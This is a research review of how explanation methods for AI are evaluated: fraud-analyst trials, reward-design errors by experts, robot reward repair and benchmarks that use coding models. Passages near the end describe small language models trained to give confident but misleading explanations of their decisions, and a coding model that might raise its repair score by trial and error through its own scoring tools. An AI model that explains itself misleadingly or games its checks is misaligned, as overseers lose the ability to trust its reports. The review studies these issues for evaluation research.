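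$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{legitimate, rejected}}+3\,V_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where each *V* is the total value of the orders of that kind.

| | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
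| With SHAP | 9.7% | 82% | 38% | 11% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 81% | 41% | 12% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83% | 39% | 8% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 83% | 39% | 10% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81% | 30% | 10% | 62 |

None of the three tools significantly improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone, on any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 15 seconds per order. Even so, the analysts said they were sure of their decisions more often with the tools than with the score alone, by over ten percentage points. They were less confident with the fake explanations but did about as well.

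Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure here, because someone who approved every order would have scored 85%, more than the analysts did in any condition.

One weakness was that all three analysts saw the conditions in the same sequence, with the order details first, then the score, then SHAP, and the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have looked slow partly because it was the first type of explanation the analysts saw, before they had learned to ignore unhelpful ones.

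### What changed between the two experiments

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from that of the earlier study, which they say attributed a significant rise in accuracy to the explanations. But in that study, Jesus and colleagues reported that the rise over the score alone was not significant. The results of the two experiments differ more on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by nearly 6 in the second, than on the effect of the explanations.

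The real fraud rate and the payoff measure do not seem to account for the change. We can check this by applying the 15% fraud rate and the retailer's costs to the analysts' hit and false-alarm rates in the first experiment, treating all orders as equally valuable. Regret is then about 13.8% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with the explanations, so the explanations would still have looked helpful.

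The analysts' performance with the score alone changed most. They caught 25% of fraud and rejected 20% of legitimate orders in the first experiment, compared with 49% and 12% in the second. Their performance with the explanations improved by less. The first experiment had only 200 orders in the score condition, so the differences in accuracy between that condition and the explanations had a margin of error of about 9 points. An unlucky sample may have made the explanations look good by comparison. The analysts may also have behaved differently when fraud was less common or when they could pass on a difficult order. These changes came together, so the data are not enough to separate their effects.

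The more realistic fraud rate also made the second experiment's hit rates less precise, despite its larger samples. At a rate of 15%, 500 orders include about 75 fraudulent ones, whereas 300 orders at 50% include 150. The analysts caught 8 to 11 percentage points less fraud with the tools than with the score alone, but the margin of error on each difference is about 16 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect on how much fraud they caught, though it gives good evidence that the explanations slowed them down.

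### Matching papers with reviewers

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two of the fraud researchers, describe their group's next project, a proxy study of how conference organisers use a language model's similarity score to match submitted papers with reviewers.

*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used news articles in place of papers and reviewers. 271 people on Prolific read short summaries and chose which of three articles each came from. In the 12 hard questions out of 16, all three articles were on the same subject, and the one with the highest similarity score was correct only a third of the time. On these questions, people who saw no highlighting in the articles were right 47% of the time. Those who saw SHAP's highlights, which marked the words that had influenced the score, were right 35% of the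 time, barely better than guessing. Those who saw each article's main sentences highlighted were right 37% of the time. The best method highlighted sentences similar in meaning to those in the summary, and raised accuracy to 59%. In every group that saw highlights, most people said the highlights were helpful.

SHAP may have done harm because it explained a score that was no better than a guess on the hard questions. The best method pointed people to evidence they needed for the decision, without explaining the model. Similarly, someone checking a reward might benefit more from a comparison between the reward and the user's wishes than from an account of how the robot calculates its next move.

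These results agree with those from the fraud analysts, but they don't show that crowdworkers can stand in for conference organisers. Anyone can compare two news stories, but an organiser knows the field and many of the reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar also tried an even cheaper substitute for practitioners, a machine-learning model trained to make the decision from the same information. Its results agreed with the negative findings on fraud. Chen and Talwalkar recommend such simulations only for choosing which explanations to test on people, since a program may use information that a person would overlook.

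### Experts who write the wrong reward

An experiment on reward design suggests caution about treating experts' judgement as the standard, even if lay participants are an uncertain guide. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty.

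Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving one point for every step without hunger and none otherwise would have been correct. But 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent maximising it would do worse than it should in at least one layout. Most of the rewards (83%) were right when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were still right when the two were in opposite corners.

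One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks there hungry, eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and walks back hungry and thirsty. Even if it never becomes thirsty on the way there, it earns roughly

$$9\times0.3+10\times1-9\times1=3.7$$

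points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand by the water and starve.

The expert had ranked the four situations sensibly but had not considered how points add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants thought this way, while 30% mentioned at some point that rewards accumulate. Earlier research had found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

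Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards to a learning algorithm or its settings. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the expert had tried and abandoned did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is hard to pass. If an expert tried four rewards and their ranking under each algorithm was random, the final choice would rank first under all three only once in 64 times. The finding that half of the rewards were simply wrong is more worrying.

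The experiment had no lay group, so it does not show that expertise is useless. Participants also wrote rewards rather than checking them, and they received no explanation of what they had written. Booth and colleagues suggest testing whether reward decomposition would help. But the result is a good reason not to use an expert's own reward, or an expert's approval, as the standard for judging whether a reward is correct. Asking several experts may not help much if they make the same mistake. Another reason for caution is that the formal-methods experts were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Booth and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the best policy for each reward and checking it against a goal they had fixed in advance.

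Language models now write and revise many rewards, which leaves experts with more to check. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots trained on such rewards. Their ratings agreed well on whether a robot had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, even for experts. Practitioners may lack even more basic information. Of the ten publications on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the learning problem, including its reward.

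Even when experts notice an error, they may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, but changed their own ratings about equally often in both cases (21% and 17%).

### Small samples

Researchers who study practitioners can often recruit only a few, and giving each person more cases helps only up to a point. Suppose the benefit of an explanation varies from analyst to analyst with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three analysts, the 95% margin of error on the average benefit for analysts in general is about 12 points, even if each reviews a million orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues' three participants were all the analysts available for that retailer's system, so their results are more reliable as evidence about that retailer than about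 fraud analysts elsewhere.

Lay participants are easier to recruit, but many studies with them are also too small. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared how fast people with and without explanations improved at working with an agent. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but it was not significant with 38 participants (*p* = 0.087). The study would have needed about 46 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

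*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) found no significant differences between three groups with 39 people in total. Only 30 returned for a later test, including 12 of the 14 in the control group but 8 of the 13 who had to explain the robot's behaviour to themselves. If the people who struggled were the ones who didn't return, the later test overstates how well that second group did. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used a pilot study to calculate that they needed 55 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

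### Attention, pay and AI tools

Inattentive participants make real effects look smaller. If a share *g* of people in every group guess, the difference between the groups is multiplied by 1 − *g*, and a study needs about 1/(1 − *g*)² times as many people to detect it. If a fifth of participants guess, the study needs about 56% more people.

Excluding inattentive participants is reasonable if the same rule applies to every group. Kim and colleagues dropped 4 of 275 people for failing simple attention checks. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), dropped 5 of 37 crowdworkers for finishing a survey in under ten minutes, faster than any expert had finished a similar one. They had also required crowdworkers to pass at least half of 12 training tasks. Such rules improve the data, but the remaining lay participants may be more careful than ordinary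 users.

Paying for correct answers encourages effort, but a bonus that shrinks with time can leave people very little reason to read carefully. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement. Kim and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers that fell from 50% of the basic pay for a question answered within 30 seconds to 30% after a minute. Under this scheme, someone who answers at once and is right 35% of the time earns an average bonus of 17.5% of basic pay, while someone who takes over a minute and is right 59% of the time earns 17.7%.

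Paying the same amount for every correct answer also teaches participants to treat all errors as equal. To earn the most, they should reject an order only if the chance of fraud is above 50%. With the retailer's costs, and no senior colleague to ask, an analyst should reject it whenever the chance is above 21%:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+3}\approx0.21$$

A study that pays crowdworkers this way could therefore find a lower hit rate than the same people would achieve if a miss cost them more.

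Crowdworkers can also give the task to an AI tool. A language model could easily point out that a list of reward weights has a 0 beside lava, and the study would then measure the model's ability instead of the participant's. This could exaggerate the benefit of written explanations in particular, because a worker can paste a list of weights into a chatbot more easily than a video of a robot. Attention checks would not reliably catch this, since the same tool can answer them. Palod and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI tools, but that does not reveal whether someone used one during the study. Researchers could watch participants work or give everyone the same tool. Providing a tool may be more realistic for practitioners, who often use one in their jobs.

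### When lay people are the right participants

Lay participants are sometimes the right people to recruit. Singh and colleagues chose people without AI expertise because the study's explanations were meant for such users. For some norms, the people affected are also the best judges of what the rule should be. The people who live with a household robot know whether it may enter a bedroom while someone is asleep, even if they need an engineer to write that rule in temporal logic. Similarly, most adults know that a shopper should not leave with unpaid goods.

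Crowdworkers can also be potential users. Liao and colleagues asked 32 crowdworkers with financial investments what they would want from explanations of an AI investment adviser, and compared their answers with those of 35 researchers and other specialists in explainable AI. Both groups wanted explanations to be truthful about how the AI works and open about their own limits. The groups did not differ significantly in how their priorities changed with the purpose of the explanation, though the crowdworkers cared more about having explanations tailored to them. The study measured preferences, however, and people who want the same things from an explanation may still differ greatly in how many faults they find using it.

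Online studies usually tell participants what the robot is supposed to do, which removes the advantage of asking lay people. Researchers could instead ask participants what they would want from a robot in their own home, then plant a fault that conflicts with their answers. Muslimani and colleagues warn of a related problem, which is that their measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes.

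Lay users and engineers may also need different tests because they have different jobs. A resident who sees the robot heading for lava can say it should not go there, but it may take an engineer to find the weight of 0.

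## Repair tasks, carried out by people or by software

In a repair task, people correct a faulty system instead of describing what is wrong with it. They act on an explanation by changing the reward, demonstrating the task again or answering questions about what they want. The experimenter then scores the new reward or the resulting agent. Participants do not choose from a list of options that could suggest the answer, and an explanation does not improve the score if it only makes them feel informed.

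The score depends on the explanation, but also on the participant's skill and on how well the software turns the participant's actions into a new reward. And anyone who receives a repair task already knows that something is broken.

### Demonstrating the task again

A robot that learns from demonstrations can end up with the wrong reward because its teacher was concentrating on something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The teacher keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or whether the teacher just wasn't thinking about it. In their model, the probability that a teacher demonstrates a route τ is

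$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the route, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is the feature's true importance to the teacher, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the teacher paid to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product of attention and importance, so a neglected feature looks the same as an unimportant one.

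Merker and colleagues' software looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the teacher had been attending to them. It then reports the uncertain feature to the teacher, who gives new demonstrations that focus on it. The software would probably miss the lava robot's fault. If no demonstration includes lava, the lava feature never varies, and the software treats low variation as a sign that the teacher was attending to the feature.

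In the experiment, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Merker and colleagues told them that the robot was bad at the task, and that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. For each of two faults, one involving a laptop and one involving a nearby person, participants gave three new demonstrations under each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, they received no further information, first watched the robot do the task once with its current reward, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about.

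The software then learned a reward from the original and new demonstrations together. Merker and colleagues took the routes that this reward ranked highest and scored their true quality from 0 (the worst available route) to 1 (the best). New demonstrations raised this score by 0.021 on average when people had the explanation, but lowered it by 0.018 when people had no information and by 0.016 when people had watched the robot.

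The differences were significant, but they came mainly from how the software interpreted the new demonstrations, rather than from better demonstrations. Only in the explanation condition did the software treat them as evidence mainly about the named feature. When Merker and colleagues switched this off, the score in that condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two. When they switched it on in all three conditions, the scores no longer differed significantly (*p* ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

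Most of the gain therefore came from telling the software what the demonstrations were about. Merker and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the software can assume this only if people know which feature to focus on. People did follow the instruction. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed, because they didn't know what the robot had got wrong about it and interpreted the request differently. Some took it to mean a safe working distance, and others took it to mean as far away as possible.

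Watching the robot was the condition closest to unaided detection. Participants knew all four aims and that the robot was failing at something, yet they often picked the wrong feature. One run was probably too little evidence, but many users would study less than that before accepting a robot.

### Answering the robot's questions

Asking for another demonstration relies on the same person who struggled with the task the first time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ran a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, in which people compared two simulated routes on a screen and chose the better one. The faulty reward came from a simulated teacher who had ignored either a laptop or a nearby person.

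Twelve people answered ten questions about each fault in each of four conditions, which combined two changes in a 2×2 design. With the first change, participants read which feature the robot was uncertain about and were asked to focus on it. With the second, the software started with what Merker and colleagues call an informed prior, meaning that it kept what it had learned about the well-taught features, discarded its beliefs about the neglected one, and assumed that irrelevant objects did not matter.

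After ten questions, the explanation and the informed prior had each significantly improved the recovered reward (*p* < 0.001 for both), and each made the other more effective. Used separately, they helped about equally. People with explanations also found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and one liked balancing all the features instead.

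Here too, an explanation changes what the software does. Suppose that all four features matter equally, and that route A is one unit better than route B on distance from the laptop but two units worse on keeping the mug upright. Under the standard model of such choices, someone who considers everything picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}\approx0.27$$

while someone who considers only the laptop picks A with probability 0.73. Software that mistook the second person's answer for an overall judgement would conclude that spilling coffee hardly matters. Merker and colleagues' method avoids this by interpreting guided answers as answers about the named feature alone, and it chooses its questions to suit. But they did not repeat the check from their first study, in which every condition used the same interpretation. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from people's answers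 and how much from the way the software used them.

The study also included only two faults. Merker and colleagues generated the simulated teacher's demonstrations once and gave every participant the same starting point. This made the conditions easy to compare and may be one reason the results were so consistent from person to person. But recruiting more people would not have shown whether the explanations help with other faults.

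### When to stop asking

Whether explanations appear to help can depend on when an experiment stops. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the software learned about the neglected feature quickly from guided answers. But as the number of questions grew, a robot with the ordinary prior levelled off at a lower reward with guided answers than with unguided ones in all four settings tested. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, the reward peaked early and then declined.

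The reason is that guided answers contain no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. The software limits the overall size of the weights:

$$\sum_i w_i^2\le 1$$

If four features matter equally, each should have a weight of 0.5. If a long series of answers about the laptop raises its weight to 0.9, the other three can be at most 0.25 each, assuming they are equal. The robot then gives distance from the laptop more than three times the weight of any other feature, and would spill the coffee to avoid going near the laptop.

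The simulated people considered only the named feature. Real people probably consider other features too, so the decline may be weaker in practice. Researchers could test this by asking more than ten questions and reporting the score after each answer. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the uncertain features become clearer, but have not tested this on people.

### Correcting a fault that somebody has named

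In both robot experiments, participants knew the right objectives before they started. In the explanation conditions, they also knew which feature needed work, which Merker and colleagues took from the answer key rather than from their detection software. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of directing people's attention, but it means the experiments tested correction, not detection. No participant had to discover that the reward was wrong, and none worked with a sound reward, so the experiments provide no false-alarm rate.

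In real use, the software will sometimes name the wrong feature. In the simulations, this made the informed prior discard good information, so the robot started with a worse reward and needed more answers to recover. A person might make the problem worse by concentrating on the wrong feature as instructed, or might object that the robot already handles that feature well. Neither experiment tested how people respond when the software names the wrong feature.

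An aid that doesn't name the fault leaves more of the work to people. Muslimani and colleagues tested one with 11 practitioners, using the same hungry-and-thirsty grid for which half of Booth and colleagues' experts had written a wrong reward. Participants chose between reward functions, and a choice counted as a success if the reward produced an agent that did the task well. The aid was a number showing how far a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. If there are no ties, it is

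$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs of trajectories that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and *Q* the number they rank in opposite orders. If they agree on nine pairs out of ten, the result is 0.8. The number raised the success rate by 41% compared with seeing only the reward functions.

This task involved choosing among ready-made rewards rather than repairing one. The number compares a reward with what someone wants, but it isn't really an explanation, because it doesn't show which behavior the reward encourages. It is also only as good as the pairs used to calculate it. If none of them involves lava, a reward that ignores lava can still score a perfect 1.

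Repair may not need an explanation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* describes a program that learns a correction to add to a person's faulty reward, using only the person's preferences between trajectories. The program concentrates on situations that the original reward scores too highly. To be worth having, an explanation should lead to a better reward than such a program can learn from the same number of human answers.

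### A coding model as the engineer

Repair experiments with people are slow, especially when each repair means retraining an agent. Rachum and colleagues have proposed a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would replace the human engineer with a language model that writes and runs code. It has no results yet. The benchmark would give the model a broken agent and one explanation method, which the model could use repeatedly to test hypotheses. The model could also read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent.

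Several of the planned faults are in rewards. In the treasure grid, one fault caps high rewards during training, so large and small treasures look the same. A data-centre cooling system learns to keep changing its settings, which reduces energy use at each moment but breaks temperature limits over time. A traffic-light controller learns to switch rapidly, which lets more cars through per second while queues grow. Other faults are in perception, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high.

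The repair score is the share of the lost performance that the coding model recovers:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Here *P* is how well an agent does the intended task, and the clean agent is one without the fault. Rachum and colleagues count anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. With invented figures, the results for one fault might be:

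| | Performance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken agent | 20 | 0 |
| Repaired without an explanation method | 52 | 0.4 |
| Repaired with an explanation method | 68 | 0.6 |
| Repaired by a model told what the fault is | 92 | 0.9 |
| Clean agent | 100 | 1 |

The coding model scores 0.2 higher with the explanation method than without it, and 0.5 higher when it is told the fault, so the explanation provides two fifths of the benefit of being told the answer. The informed model still falls 0.1 short of a perfect score because the repair can be difficult even when the cause is known. Rachum and colleagues treat the informed model's score as a rough upper limit, since a very good explanation could conceivably help more than a one-sentence description of the fault.

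Rachum and colleagues also predict that some explanation will make repair worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. If the repaired agent's performance fell to 12, the formula would give −0.1, but the reported score would be 0, the same as for a repair that changed nothing. They therefore plan to report the formula's result without limits as well.

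The formula can't score a repair if the test situations don't expose the fault. On maps without lava, for example, the broken lava robot performs exactly as well as the clean one, so the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. A benchmark therefore has to test agents in situations where the fault matters, and its designers must already know which situations those are. The denominator is also 0 for an agent that was sound before the repair. Researchers who wanted to know whether explanations lead a coding model to "repair" sound agents would need a separate measure of how much damage the model does.

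Another problem is that the coding model has tools for scoring its work. If these tools measure how well the agent does the intended task, the model could raise the score by trial and error without understanding the fault. Engineers with a misspecified reward usually have no such score. If they did, they could train the agent on it instead of looking for the error.

### Giving the baseline the same resources

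The comparison is fair only if the coding model or person working without an explanation has everything else that the explanation group has. *Pando* shows how much this can matter. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions honestly, some learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts, and some learned no explanations.

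Two larger language models acted as the investigator. They received ten of a copy's decisions, worked out a rule, and used it to predict the rest. In some conditions they also received the copy's continuation of an answer beginning "yes, because" or "no, because", or the output of a tool that examines the copy's internal activity. The table gives the percentage of decisions they predicted correctly.

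| | Copies trained without explanations | Copies with honest explanations | Copies with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus the best internal tool | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

For the honest copies, the best tool improved an investigator's results by 6.4 percentage points over ten decisions alone, but an investigator who read the copy's own explanation did 2.4 points better than one with the tool. A researcher who left out the explanation condition would have credited the tool with revealing something that the copy would have disclosed anyway. When the copies gave no explanations or misleading ones, the best tool still beat the ten decisions by about four points. Most of the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in any column, much as some tools in AuditBench did well by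 themselves but failed to help an investigator.

The number of example decisions also mattered. With three instead of ten, the best tool's lead for copies without honest explanations was about ten points. Zhong and colleagues' investigators predicted decisions rather than repairing anything, and the hidden rules were not really objectives. But a repair experiment involves the same choice of baseline. Participants who get an explanation and 20 runs of the robot should be compared with participants who get only the 20 runs.

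### Answers from memory

A language model may also have memorized the answer before it reads the explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual components of smaller language models do. Claude could design and run its own experiments, and its conclusions agreed fairly well with published research on six tasks. But when Haklay and colleagues asked it about one well-known case without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their functions from memory. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of having memorized the case.

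This was hard to spot from the ordinary results, because Claude did not mention recognising the case, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some answers wrong. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced increasing amounts of the experimental results with noise. Claude's performance fell sharply once noise replaced more than about 70% of the results, so it was using the evidence at least partly. Below that level its performance barely changed, perhaps because it filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise.

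The faults in a repair benchmark may be just as familiar. The lava example dates from 2017, and a language model may notice a missing lava penalty only because it has read about it. Rachum and colleagues plan to check whether the coding model can identify each fault from a description before it sees the agent, and to add new combinations of faults. They also hope the baseline will expose improvements that come only from memory. But subtracting the baseline removes only what the model remembers without help. If an explanation leads the model to recall a published fault and its usual remedy, the explanation is credited with a repair that it could not have produced for an unfamiliar fault.

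Haklay and colleagues also found errors in the answer key. Published research had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 further examples it attended most to that word only 42% of the time, so a correct answer about that component could have lost marks. A repair score avoids this problem, provided that researchers measure the agent's performance correctly, because it doesn't require an agreed description of the fault.

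### A neural network that reads explanations

Software can also take the place of the reader without repairing anything. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) did this for a reward learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where a player rescues people and fights the fire. Each explanation shows part of a run beside an alternative that starts from the same point, with the average reward for each. For example, if the alternative leaves someone behind and gets a lower reward, the reader can infer that the reward favours rescues.

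The reader was a neural network. It learned from 800 of these pairs, which the researchers had converted into 46 numerical features, then predicted the rewards for new pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned much more from carefully chosen pairs than from random ones. Pairs with a large difference in reward were particularly useful, but prioritizing short pairs did not seem to help.

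Wehner and colleagues say that these results don't prove the explanations would help people. They expect brevity to matter more for people, who can compare only a few features at once. A person would also be unlikely to read 800 pairs. The network was doing a prediction task, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the reward was right.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing fault-finding in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They trained programs like the one Chen and Talwalkar used in place of fraud analysts. One task for these programs was to decide whether a model had learned from data with a systematic error. When one explanation was much more useful than another to the programs, it was also much more useful to people. Chen and colleagues recommend ignoring small differences in the programs' results.

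### What software can screen for

A program can show whether an explanation contains the information needed to find or repair a fault. If a trained program can't use an explanation to tell faulty rewards from sound ones, people probably can't either. Unlike a study with a dozen participants, a program can also test an explanation on hundreds of faults, repeat each test, and show which kinds of fault the explanation helps with.

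Rachum and colleagues suggest that an explanation that fails to help a coding model is unlikely to help a person. This seems right for explanations that add information, but much less so for those that direct attention. The participants in the robot studies already knew that the robot should avoid the laptop. A program that attends fully to every feature would gain little from a reminder, so researchers who test with one could reject a reminder that a busy person needs. Software may also read a page of numbers more easily than a person but miss something odd in a video that a person would notice at once.

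Language models are an uncertain substitute for human participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment on how accurate people think news headlines are, with language models as participants. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that the models' answers differed notably from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. They recommend checking the models against people for every new use. Rachum and colleagues plan such a check, comparing the coding model's verdicts on explanations with those of about 12 people with software experience.

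However, a coding model's results can matter in their own right. Developers increasingly use language models to find and fix bugs, and they will want to know which explanations help the model. In that case the model is the intended user, so it doesn't have to resemble a person.

Screening explanation methods with an imperfect software test can still save a lot of work when the explanations are meant for people. Suppose 4 out of 20 methods help people, and the software test passes 3 of those 4 and 4 of the other 16. The researchers then need to test 7 methods on people instead of 20, though they miss one that helps. But they can't know how many good methods the software test rejects unless they also test some of the rejected ones on people.

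Software cannot show whether people would notice a fault that nobody had mentioned, keep reading after the tenth explanation, or stop using a robot they had doubts about. It also cannot supply the standard that a repaired reward has to meet. In Merker and colleagues' first study, the "true" reward weighted all four aims equally. A participant who cared more about spilled coffee than about the laptop, and taught the robot accordingly, would have lowered the score even if the robot did exactly what that person wanted.
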